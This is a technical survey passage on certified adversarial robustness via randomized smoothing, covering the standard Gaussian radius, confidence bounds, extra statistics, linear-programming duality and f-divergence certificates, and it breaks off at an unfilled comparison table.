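# Robustness certificates for smoothed classifiers that use more than the top-class probability

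## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction from one probability

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. Without such protection, an attacker can usually make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers have proposed many defences that withstood known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one particular input, no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses.

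The usual measure of a perturbation's size is its ℓ2 norm, which is its Euclidean length when the image is treated as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 1.0 could push one pixel across its whole range, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

Earlier certification methods tracked the possible effects of a perturbation through the layers of the network, and none of them scaled to networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing only requires running the original model, or base classifier, on noisy inputs, so the model can be a black box.

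### Votes, scores and certificates

To classify an input x, a smoothed classifier runs a base classifier on many copies of x, each with fresh random noise added. The noise comes from a smoothing distribution P. In the standard method P is Gaussian, so every pixel value receives an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. In hard-vote smoothing, the base classifier's output on each noisy copy counts as one vote, and the prediction is the class with the most votes. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that the base classifier returns this class on a noisy copy. It depends only on the model, the input and P, and the class's share of the votes is an estimate of it.

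Most classifiers also output a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class. Score-averaging smoothing averages those scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used averaged scores to build attacks for training but certified the hard-vote version. A hard vote counts a copy classified with 51% confidence the same as one classified with 99%, as Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, so the two kinds of smoothing can disagree. With two classes, if 60% of the copies give a class a score of 0.51 and the other 40% give it 0.01, that class wins the vote but loses under score averaging because its average score is 0.31.

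The certified radius at x is a distance within which the smoothed classifier provably keeps its prediction. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right and certifies out to r. Correctness is a separate requirement because a certificate doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that favours the same class everywhere, so every input is certified but accuracy is low. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified for the wrong class.

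### From p_A to a radius

Suppose p_A is known and an attacker adds a perturbation δ of length r. The noisy copies then scatter around x + δ instead of x. Two Gaussian distributions with nearby centres overlap heavily, so the vote shares cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues derive the exact limit on this change.

With two classes, the prediction stays the same at x + δ if the base classifier still returns the winning class on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. We don't know the shape of a large network's decision regions, only that the network returns the winning class with probability p_A on noisy copies of x. The derivation therefore uses the worst-case classifier, which is the function that returns the winning class least often around x + δ among all functions that return it with probability p_A around x. Any radius that holds for this classifier also holds for the real model.

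Finding it takes a point-by-point comparison of the two clouds. At a point z, the density of the noise around x + δ divided by the density around x is

exp( (2 δ·(z − x) − r²) / (2σ²) ).

Only δ·(z − x) varies with z, and it measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the perturbation. The ratio is small behind x and large beyond x + δ. The worst-case classifier assigns the winning class to a set of points that has total probability p_A around x and as little probability as possible after the shift. This set contains the points with the lowest ratios, added in increasing order until their total probability around x reaches p_A.

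The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful way to test one statistical hypothesis against another, shows that no other plan does better. Any other set with the same probability before the shift includes some points with a higher ratio and leaves out some with a lower one. Replacing the higher-ratio points with the lower-ratio ones reduces the probability after the shift.

Since the ratio depends only on distance along δ, the cut-off is a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. The worst-case classifier therefore returns the winning class on a half-space, everything on one side of that boundary, and another class on the far side. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of this function. For the half-space to have probability p_A around x, its boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The perturbation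 brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by r, and the winning class is left with probability

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ ).

This is above one half exactly when r is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

R is the radius of the standard certificate. With σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, 0.9 gives 0.64, and 0.5 gives zero. The same argument works for more than two classes if we group all the other classes into one, because a class with over half the votes has more than any other class.

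Two earlier analyses of Gaussian smoothing, one based on differential privacy and the other on information theory, had produced smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius, R, is the largest that can be certified from p_A alone. For any perturbation longer than R, the half-space classifier has the measured p_A and still changes its prediction. A larger radius at the same noise level therefore requires either a base classifier with a higher p_A or another fact about the existing one.

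Salman and colleagues used the first approach to raise certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. They trained the base classifier against attacks on its smoothed version, without changing the certificate. Some training on noisy images is almost always necessary, since certified accuracy falls sharply for models trained only on clean ones, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) illustrates on two image benchmarks. The other approach keeps the model unchanged and takes additional measurements.

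Salman and colleagues also gave a second proof of the radius. They showed that averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise, then applying Φ⁻¹, gives a function that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The formula for R therefore also certifies a classifier that averages scores, with the winning class's mean score in place of p_A.

### Exact for flat boundaries, pessimistic for curved ones

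How much a further measurement could increase R depends on how closely the real classifier resembles the half-space. A two-class linear classifier matches it exactly. Smoothing leaves this classifier's predictions unchanged, and R equals the distance from x to the boundary. A perturbation slightly longer than R, straight toward the boundary, changes the prediction, so no further measurement could increase R.

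At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier for which R is far below the true radius. Set σ = 1 and x = 0, and let the base classifier return class 2 between −0.61 and 0.61 and class 1 everywhere else. The noisy input lands outside the interval 54% of the time, so p_A is 0.54 and the certified radius is 0.1. Moving the input in either direction makes class 1 more likely, because more of the noisy inputs then fall outside the interval, so the true radius is infinite. Widening the interval slightly can bring the certified radius arbitrarily close to zero while the true radius stays infinite.

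Real networks lie somewhere in between, and an experiment by Cohen and colleagues gives a rough idea of where. They attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, searching beyond the certified radius R of each correctly classified input. The attack changed the prediction within 1.5R for 17% of the inputs and within 2R for 53%. For the latter group, no valid certificate could have doubled the radius, however many extra statistics it used. A larger radius may be possible for the remaining inputs, but the failed attacks don't prove it.

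### Estimating the probability from votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification uses a lower confidence bound, a number that lies below the true p_A with a chosen probability such as 99.9%. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses a first batch of 100 noisy copies only to guess the winning class. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and computes the bound from the number of votes for that class. If the bound is above one half, it replaces p_A in the formula for R. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

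Clopper and Pearson published this lower bound in 1934. Each of the n votes is either for the guessed class or against it, so the number of votes for it follows a binomial distribution. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines the lower bound after k favourable votes as the smallest p at which a count of k or more would have probability above α, the allowed failure rate. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes are for the guessed class and α is 0.001 (99.9% confidence), the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ. If the probability were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ.

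The loss is much worse when the votes are unanimous. A count of n out of n has probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p solves pⁿ = α, which gives α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 3.81σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25, even if the base classifier returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. More samples raise this limit very slowly. Certifying a radius of 3σ takes about 5,100 unanimous votes, 4σ about 218,000, and 5σ about 24 million.

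The ceiling shows up plainly in the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet:

| σ | Ceiling (3.81σ) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

In the first two rows, accuracy drops to zero at the first radius above the ceiling. More noise raises the ceiling but lowers accuracy on unaltered images (the r = 0 column).

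Part of the problem is that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary when all or nearly all samples agree. Voráček showed that adding a random draw to the calculation gives the tightest valid bound. With 100,000 samples, though, the improvement is small. When all the samples agree, the certified radius would rise from 3.81σ to at least 3.84σ in half of all draws.

### The runner-up as a second statistic

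A statistic here is any number measured by querying the base classifier under noise and used in a certificate. The simplest one to add to p_A is p_B, the probability of the runner-up class, whose votes are already counted.

The half-space argument now runs twice. In the worst arrangement the winning class fills a half-space behind x, the runner-up fills a half-space ahead of x, and any other classes occupy the slab between them. A perturbation of length r lowers the first probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises the second to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two become equal at

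R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

and Cohen and colleagues proved that this, too, is the best possible radius from the numbers that go into it. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives back the one-probability formula.

If an input has p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, p_A alone certifies nothing, because the other 55% could all belong to one class, which would then be more probable than the predicted class. Knowing p_B rules that out and gives a certified radius of 0.36σ, the distance at which both classes would have a probability of 31% in the worst case.

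Most implementations discard p_B. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) note in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that many papers state their guarantees with both probabilities but set p_B to 1 − p_A in the code. Cohen and colleagues did this because they saw the remaining votes go mostly to one runner-up, in which case the substitution reduces the certified radius only slightly. Voráček's comparison suggests that the reduction can be noticeable when the noise is strong. With σ = 1, the average certified radius was 0.50 from p_A alone and 0.61 from both. The difference comes from inputs where p_A is small.

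Using p_B leaves less of the failure rate α for each bound, because two bounds must now hold at once. Voráček divides α between the two. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) object in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that this is too lenient, because α has to cover a bound for every class. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) follows the stricter practice.

The two-way split looks sound if a separate batch has already fixed the winning class. The true runner-up is then one particular class, and the rival with the most votes has at least as many votes as that class, so the upper bound is conservative. *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) proves its own version of the split assuming that the top class is known. The objection applies when the same votes also pick the winner.

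Either way, the certified radius shrinks only slightly at 100,000 samples. Under the strict rule with 1,000 classes, observed shares of 45% and 20% for the top two classes still certify a radius of about 0.34σ. The largest certifiable radius, reached when every sample gets the same class, falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Delattre and colleagues recover part of the lost radius by pooling the rarer classes into groups, so that on ImageNet α is typically split among three to five bounds.

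### What else to measure

Knowing the runner-up's probability helps when votes are spread over several classes. The interval classifier above has only two classes, so the runner-up adds nothing, but a measurement at a second noise level would help. With noise of σ = 2, class 1 receives 76% of that classifier's votes. The half-space that matches p_A = 0.54 at σ = 1 would give class 1 only 52% at σ = 2, so the second measurement rules out this half-space, which had limited the radius to 0.1.

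Certificates based on average scores can also be loose for a different reason. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model that gives its top class a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. The mean alone certifies a radius of only 0.13σ, because a function that scores 1 on a half-space and 0 elsewhere could have the same mean. But the model's individual scores are all the same, and a score that never varies under Gaussian noise cannot fall when the input moves.

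Both examples are contrived, and the gains on real models will be smaller. Fitting several measurements at once is also more complicated than using a single half-space, and each new measurement needs a confidence bound and a share of the samples. Sampling is already the main computational burden, and Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify a single ImageNet image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, consider even 2,000 model runs per input too many for most deployments. The remaining questions are what else one could measure from noisy queries and whether the larger radius would justify the extra samples.

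## Certification as a search for the worst classifier that fits the measurements

The standard certificate is computed from a half-space because, of all functions with the measured p_A, a half-space has the lowest top-class probability after the perturbation. Each further measurement excludes some of those functions. If it excludes the half-space, the worst remaining function has a different shape, and finding it is an optimization problem. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, solved this problem for one measurement with a method that also works for any number of measurements.

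### Stating the problem

Let f(z) be the base classifier's output for the winning class at a point z. With hard votes, f(z) is 1 where the base classifier returns that class and 0 elsewhere; with averaged scores, it is the score for that class. Let P be the distribution of noisy copies of x, and let P(f) be the average of f over P. For hard votes, P(f) is p_A. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise to x + δ, which gives a new distribution P′. The prediction stays the same if P′(f) is above one half.

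Nobody can sample P′ for every possible δ, but measurements at x limit what P′(f) can be. Suppose there are m measured values c₁, …, c_m, where cᵢ is the average of f under a known noise distribution Qᵢ. The list starts with Q₁ = P and c₁ = p_A. The worst case is the solution of

minimise P′(f)

subject to Qᵢ(f) = cᵢ for i = 1, …, m, and 0 ≤ f(z) ≤ 1 at every z.

This is the primal problem. The real classifier is one of the candidates, so its P′(f) is at least the minimum. If the minimum is above one half for every δ of length up to r, then r is a certified radius.

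In principle, each perturbation δ poses a separate problem. But when all the noise distributions are spherically symmetric, the direction of δ makes no difference, so *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) needs to test only one perturbation of length r.

The problem is a linear program because the quantity to minimise and the constraints are sums in which each unknown is multiplied by a fixed number. The unknowns are the values f(z), one for every point z, so there are infinitely many of them, unlike in an ordinary linear program, and the sums are integrals.

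Zhang and colleagues point out that the set of candidates can be any set that contains the real classifier. If it contained nothing else, the bound would be exact but impossible to compute for a large network. Admitting every function with values between 0 and 1 makes the problem tractable but lowers the bound. Extra statistics narrow the set again, so the bound cannot fall. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) narrows the set differently, by assuming that the base classifier is a decision tree.

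### Which measurements fit

A measurement can be a constraint in the linear program if it is an average of f with fixed weights, which need not be probabilities. The gradient of the class probability gives the direction and rate of its steepest increase as x moves. Under Gaussian noise, this gradient is the average of f(z)(z − x)/σ², so *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) adds it as a constraint. The variance of the scores involves the square of f, so certificates that use it need a modified problem.

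A ratio of two probabilities does not fit either, and treating it as if it did can produce a false certificate. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, studied classifiers that discard some noisy copies and count votes only among the others. In their one-dimensional example, σ is 1, copies above 1 vote for class 1, copies below −1 vote for class 0, and the classifier discards the rest. At x = −0.1, class 0 receives 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula turns that share into a radius of 0.19, even though the prediction changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

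The formula fails because the number of discarded copies also changes as x moves. The probability that a copy both survives the filter and votes for class 0 is an ordinary average of a fixed f. This probability and the matching one for class 1 give a radius of exactly 0.1.

### One multiplier per statistic

To bound the minimum, attach a number λᵢ, called a multiplier, to each measurement and consider

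P′(f) + Σ λᵢ ( cᵢ − Qᵢ(f) ).

For any f that matches the measurements, every bracket is zero and the whole expression equals P′(f). Now drop the matching requirement and minimise the expression over all functions with values between 0 and 1. Writing p′ and qᵢ for the densities of P′ and Qᵢ, we can rearrange it as

Σ λᵢcᵢ + ∫ f(z) ( p′(z) − Σ λᵢqᵢ(z) ) dz.

No constraint links one point to another any more, so the minimisation is easy. Set f(z) to 1 wherever the bracket is negative and to 0 wherever it is positive. The result is

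D(λ) = Σ λᵢcᵢ − ∫ ( Σ λᵢqᵢ(z) − p′(z) )₊ dz,

where (t)₊ is t if t is positive and zero otherwise. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make D as large as possible. It has m unknowns instead of infinitely many.

Every choice of multipliers gives a sound lower bound. The real classifier matches the measurements, so the first expression equals the true P′(f) for that classifier. D(λ) is the smallest value of that expression over a set that includes the real classifier, so it cannot exceed the true P′(f). Bad multipliers give a bound that is too low to be useful.

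Suppose the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5, the top-class probability is 0.9 and the perturbation has length 0.5. With a multiplier of 1, the integral in D is the total variation distance between P and P′, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. This multiplier guarantees that the class keeps a probability of at least 0.517, which is enough to certify the perturbation. A multiplier of 5 guarantees only 0.45. The best multiplier is about 2.2 and guarantees 0.611, the same as the half-space formula from the previous section.

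This agreement is an instance of strong duality, which means that the best multipliers make D equal to the minimum of the primal problem. With one statistic, the minimum of P′(f) plotted against the measured value c is a convex curve, because averaging two candidate functions gives another candidate whose values of P(f) and P′(f) are also averages. For a fixed λ, D is a straight line in c with slope λ, and it never rises above the curve. At every point of a convex curve, except possibly its ends, some straight line touches it from below, and the slope of that line is the best multiplier.

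Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality for one statistic, and Li and colleagues for two, provided that both problems have solutions. Zhang and colleagues then rederived the certificates for Gaussian and Laplace noise without the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For Laplace noise of scale b, the certified radius is −b ln(2(1 − p_A)), where the size of a perturbation is the sum of its absolute pixel changes.

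With a single statistic, the integral in D is, up to scaling, a hockey-stick divergence, which is a type of f-divergence. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) notes in its review that hockey-stick divergences can recover the optimal certificate. Other f-divergences replace P′ with a larger set of distributions, which can loosen the bound but may make it easier to compute.

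The dual also makes sampling error easy to handle. One replaces cᵢ with its lower confidence bound if its multiplier is positive and with its upper confidence bound if the multiplier is negative. If all the confidence bounds hold, D is valid for every choice of multipliers at once, so one can choose them after looking at the samples without using any more of the allowed failure rate.

### The generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma

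The minimisation that produced D also shows what the worst-case classifier looks like. Suppose that for some numbers k₁, …, k_m a function f* satisfies

- f*(z) = 1 where p′(z) < Σ kᵢqᵢ(z),
- f*(z) = 0 where p′(z) > Σ kᵢqᵢ(z),

and takes any values between 0 and 1 where the two sides are equal. If f* reproduces all the measured values, then no other function that reproduces them has a smaller P′(f). This is the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma.

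Mohapatra and colleagues give a short proof. Let f be any competitor, and multiply f(z) − f*(z) by p′(z) − Σ kᵢqᵢ(z). Where the second factor is positive, f* is 0 and the first factor cannot be negative. Where the second factor is negative, f* is 1 and the first factor cannot be positive. The product is therefore never negative. Integrating it over all z gives

P′(f) − P′(f*) ≥ Σ kᵢ ( Qᵢ(f) − Qᵢ(f*) ),

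and the right-hand side is zero because both functions match the measurements.

Work on smoothing usually credits the lemma to *A Generalization of the Neyman-Pearson Fundamental Lemma* (Chernoff and Scheffe, 1952), which treats a broader problem where the quantity to optimise can depend on several integrals. The version above is older, and Dantzig and Wald (1951), in *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson*, attribute it to Neyman and Pearson, who had shown only that a set of this form is optimal if one can find it. Dantzig and Wald proved that an optimal set exists whenever some set satisfies the constraints, and that under a mild condition it must have this form.

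With p_A as the only statistic, the rule compares the density ratio p′/p with a constant. For Gaussian noise this gives the half-space, and the constant is the best multiplier. With an additional distribution Q that has density q, dividing by p turns the rule into

p′(z)/p(z) < k₁ + k₂ q(z)/p(z).

The cut-off now varies from place to place. If k₂ is positive, the winning class can extend further in the direction of the perturbation where the noise density is higher under Q than under P, and the boundary is generally curved.

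When the gradient is also measured, the worst-case classifier of Mohapatra and colleagues is a slab in the direction that limits the radius, with the winning class between two parallel planes. For p_A = 0.9, the half-space has the steepest possible gradient and gives the standard radius of 1.28σ. If the measured gradient is half as steep, the planes lie 1.43σ ahead of x and 1.98σ behind it, and the certified radius rises to 1.43σ.

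Ties, where the two sides of the rule are equal, have no effect under Gaussian noise because their total probability is zero. They matter when the noise is discrete, such as random replacement of words in a text. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, explain that the worst-case classifier may then need a value between 0 and 1 at a tie. They call this a fractional knapsack problem, after the problem of filling a bag with the most valuable load when items can be divided. If the input also contains an image with Gaussian noise, the ties disappear because the combined density ratio varies continuously.

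### A worked example with four cells

Sometimes the infinite problem reduces to a few unknowns. If the relevant densities keep constant ratios to one another throughout a region, the certificate depends only on how often the base classifier returns the winning class in that region, not on where it does so. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with uniform noise over a cube. The original and shifted cubes divide space into four regions: the part covered only by the original, the overlap, the part covered only by the shifted cube, and everything outside both. The worst-case classifier places as much of p_A as possible in the part covered only by the original cube, because that part has zero probability after the shift.

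The following example also has four regions, or cells, but all four have positive probability before and after the shift.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, noise around x | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| P′, noise after the shift | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Q, additional noise | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose first that the only measurement is P(f) = 0.7. The ratios of P′ to P in the four cells are 0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4. The worst-case classifier fills the cells in that order, so it returns the winning class everywhere in cells 1 and 2, which uses up exactly 0.7, and nowhere in cells 3 and 4. After the shift, the class has probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30, which is below one half, so there is no certificate.

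This classifier never returns the winning class in cells 3 and 4, where Q puts all its noise. Now suppose that sampling from Q gives Q(f) = 0.8. The fractions of cells 3 and 4 that belong to the winning class must then add up to 1.6. The worst choice is all of cell 3 and 60% of cell 4, because cell 3 is less probable after the shift and uses up more of the 0.7. These portions account for 0.26 of P(f) and contribute 0.54 to P′(f).

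Cells 1 and 2 must supply the remaining 0.44 of P(f). All of cell 1 supplies 0.40 and contributes 0.10 after the shift. The other 0.04 comes from 13% of cell 2, which contributes 0.027 after the shift. The total after the shift is 0.667, which is enough for a certificate.

The dual confirms that no other arrangement does worse. In the two partly filled cells, both sides of the rule in the lemma must be equal:

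- cell 2: 0.2 = 0.3λ₁,
- cell 4: 0.4 = 0.1λ₁ + 0.5λ₂.

Both multipliers are therefore 2/3. The measured values contribute (2/3)(0.7 + 0.8) = 1 to D. The integral subtracts 0.167 for each of cells 1 and 3, which leaves 0.667 again.

So far we have assumed that Q(f) is known exactly. Suppose instead that we draw 30 samples from Q and 24 of them fall in the winning class. The share is still 80%, but at 99.9% confidence we can conclude only that Q(f) is slightly above 0.5. With Q(f) = 0.5, the worst-case classifier assigns the winning class to all of cells 1 and 3 and a third of cell 2. Its probability after the shift is then 0.467, which is below 0.5, so the prediction can no longer be certified.

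Because Q(f) is multiplied by 2/3, lowering it by 0.3 lowers the guarantee by 0.2. The break-even value of Q(f) is 0.55, where the guarantee is exactly one half. If we still treat P(f) as known, 60 samples with 48 in the winning class would give a lower confidence bound of about 0.60 on Q(f), which would restore the certificate.

An additional distribution can also help when the class is less common under it than the worst case requires. Suppose Q instead puts half its noise on cell 1 and half on cell 2, and Q(f) is again 0.8. The original worst-case classifier would have given Q(f) = 1, so it is excluded, and the guarantee rises from 0.30 to 0.40, with multipliers of 1.5 on P and −0.5 on Q. Because the multiplier on Q is negative, this certificate would need an upper confidence bound on Q(f). Q(f) has the same value as before, but the guarantee falls short of one half because Q puts its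 noise on different cells.

### When a new statistic helps

If a worst-case classifier for the smaller problem already matches the measured value of a new statistic, adding that statistic as a constraint does not raise the minimum. The classifier still satisfies every constraint, and its P′(f) is unchanged. In the dual, the best multiplier for the new statistic can then be zero.

The converse also holds for exact measurements. If every worst-case classifier of the smaller problem gives the wrong value, every remaining candidate has a larger P′(f), so the minimum rises. The increase may be very small, or smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

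Under Gaussian noise with p_A as the only existing statistic, this test requires one calculation. For each direction of the perturbation the worst-case classifier is a single half-space, whose boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂, this half-space has probability

Φ( σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/σ₂ ).

If p_A is 0.9 and the second noise is twice as strong, the half-space returns the winning class on 73.9% of the more heavily perturbed copies. If the base classifier does so at exactly the same rate, the second measurement does not increase the certified radius. Any other rate, higher or lower, rules out the half-space and allows a larger radius.

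With uniform noise, there can be many worst-case classifiers. In the cube example, once class A fills the region covered only by the original cube, the rest of p_A can go anywhere in the overlap. A new measurement improves the certificate only if it rules out all of these arrangements.

In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) applied a similar test to real models, using noise distributed uniformly over a ball. If the certificate from p_A alone is the best possible, enlarging the ball must lower the probability of the winning class, so an increase shows that further measurements could improve the certificate. They tested three models trained on uniform noise, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Increasing the ball's radius by 0.05 raised the probability for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

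This suggests that the standard certificate can often be improved, but the count shows little about the size of the possible gain. A tiny increase in the probability counts as much as a large one, and some tiny increases could be sampling error.

### When nothing can help

If the real classifier is a worst-case classifier for the smaller problem, adding more statistics cannot raise the minimum. The real classifier fits every measurement made of it, so it always remains a candidate, and its probability after the perturbation already equals the bound.

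Linear classifiers are the main case where extra measurements don't help, because they match the half-space that is the worst case in the standard certificate. Mohapatra and colleagues found that adding the gradient enlarges the certified ℓ2 radius for every classifier except a linear one.

The same can happen when the certificate uses the probabilities of the top two classes. For any such pair of probabilities, Khilji and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier whose prediction changes exactly at the certified radius.

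The boundary of a real network is never exactly flat, but it can be nearly flat over the range that the noise covers. Additional measurements are then close to the values for the half-space. With a finite number of samples, their confidence intervals may include those values, in which case the extra measurements cannot enlarge the radius.

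## Bounding the perturbed noise with f-divergences

The linear program of the previous section needs the exact noise distribution P′ around each perturbed input. Gaussian noise makes this easy, because only the length of the perturbation matters. With other kinds of noise, or other limits on the attacker, each allowed perturbation can give a different P′, and the density ratios may be too complicated to compute. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) replaces the exact set of possible P′ with a larger, simpler set that contains every distribution within a fixed distance of P, the noise distribution around x.

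A certificate that holds for the larger set is sound because the set includes every P′ the attacker can produce. The set also includes distributions that no attacker can produce, and guarding against them shrinks the certified radius. But using the larger set makes finding the worst distribution a convex problem with only a few unknowns.

The framework has an information-limited mode, which uses only p_A and p_B, and a full-information mode, which uses the whole distribution of the model's scores. Dvijotham and colleagues tested the framework on several image tasks and one audio task, against several kinds of perturbation, and improved on the best earlier methods in either computation time or certified robustness.

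### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Let ν be any candidate for the perturbed noise. Write u(z) for the density of ν at a point z divided by the density of P there, so that u equals 1 everywhere if the two distributions are the same. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence of ν from P is the average of f(u) over noisy copies drawn from P:

D_f(ν‖P) = E_P[ f(u(z)) ].

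The divergence is never negative, because u averages to 1 under P and f is convex. The choice of f determines which departures of u from 1 count most. Rose and Oprea's *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* lists the common choices of f and the divergence each gives for Gaussian noise. In the table, t = r/σ is the length of the perturbation in units of the noise's standard deviation.

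| Divergence | f(u) | Value when Gaussian noise shifts by t |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | u ln u | t²/2 |
| Chi-squared (Pearson) | (u − 1)² | exp(t²) − 1 |
| Rényi of order α | (u^α − 1)/(α − 1), then rescaled | αt²/2 |
| Hockey-stick of order β ≥ 1 | (u − β)₊ | Φ(t/2 − ln β/t) − βΦ(−t/2 − ln β/t) |

The Rényi divergence of order α is an increasing function of an f-divergence. If H is the f-divergence for the function in the table, the Rényi divergence is ln(1 + (α − 1)H)/(α − 1), so an upper limit on one gives an upper limit on the other. The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence.

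The hockey-stick divergence is named after the graph of (u − β)₊, which is flat up to β and then rises linearly. For β ≥ 1, the divergence equals the largest value of ν(S) − βP(S) over all events S. At β = 1 this is the total variation distance. For β below 1, the definition subtracts 1 − β from this largest value so that the divergence is still zero when ν and P are the same.

Every value in the last column grows with t, so a limit on the perturbation's length gives a limit τ on the divergence. The certificate then has to hold for every ν with D_f(ν‖P) ≤ τ.

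### A program with three unknowns

In the information-limited mode, we know only p_A and p_B. The base classifier divides the noisy inputs into three regions: those it assigns to the winning class, those it assigns to the runner-up, and the rest. These regions have probabilities θ = (p_A, p_B, 1 − p_A − p_B) under P and unknown probabilities ζ = (ζ_A, ζ_B, ζ_C) under the perturbed noise.

Recording only the region of each point, and discarding its exact position, cannot increase a divergence. This is the data-processing inequality. It follows that if P′ is within τ of P, then ζ is within τ of θ, and the worst case is the solution of

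minimise ζ_A − ζ_B

subject to D_f(ζ‖θ) ≤ τ, with ζ_A, ζ_B and ζ_C non-negative and adding up to 1.

If the minimum is above zero, the winning class stays ahead of the runner-up. As before, confidence bounds replace p_A and p_B. One can also limit several divergences at once, and the problem stays convex.

Replacing distributions over images with three numbers adds no looseness beyond what comes from enlarging the set. For any ζ that satisfies the constraint, multiplying the density of P by ζ_A/p_A in the first region, by ζ_B/p_B in the second, and by the matching factor in the third gives a distribution over images whose divergence from P is exactly D_f(ζ‖θ). This distribution therefore belongs to the enlarged set, and the certificate must hold for it.

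For the KL divergence the program has a closed-form solution. With Gaussian noise, the certified radius is

σ √( −2 ln( 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)² ) ).

*CRFL* (2021) derives a closed form for KL in federated learning, where many participants train one model without pooling their data. It adds noise to the model's parameters, and its certificate covers a limited change to those parameters by participants who submit corrupted updates. The three-number program is the same because it depends on the noise only through τ.

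### The radius lost to each divergence

Suppose there are two classes, the noise is Gaussian and p_A is 0.8. The standard certificate gives a radius of 0.842σ. With a divergence-based certificate, the prediction is safe as long as the divergence limit τ is too small for the class probabilities to change from θ = (0.8, 0.2) to ζ = (0.5, 0.5).

The KL divergence between these two pairs is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223.

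A Gaussian shift has a KL divergence of t²/2, which reaches 0.223 at t = 0.668, so the certified radius is 0.668σ, about a fifth less than the standard one. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is 0.446 between the pairs and t² for the shift, so the radius is again 0.668σ. With two classes, these two divergences always give the same radius, σ√(−ln(4p_A(1 − p_A))). Order 1.5 gives 0.674σ, which is about the largest radius that any order gives here.

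The same calculation at other values of p_A shows that the ranking of the divergences is not fixed:

| Certified radius, in units of σ | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.8 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
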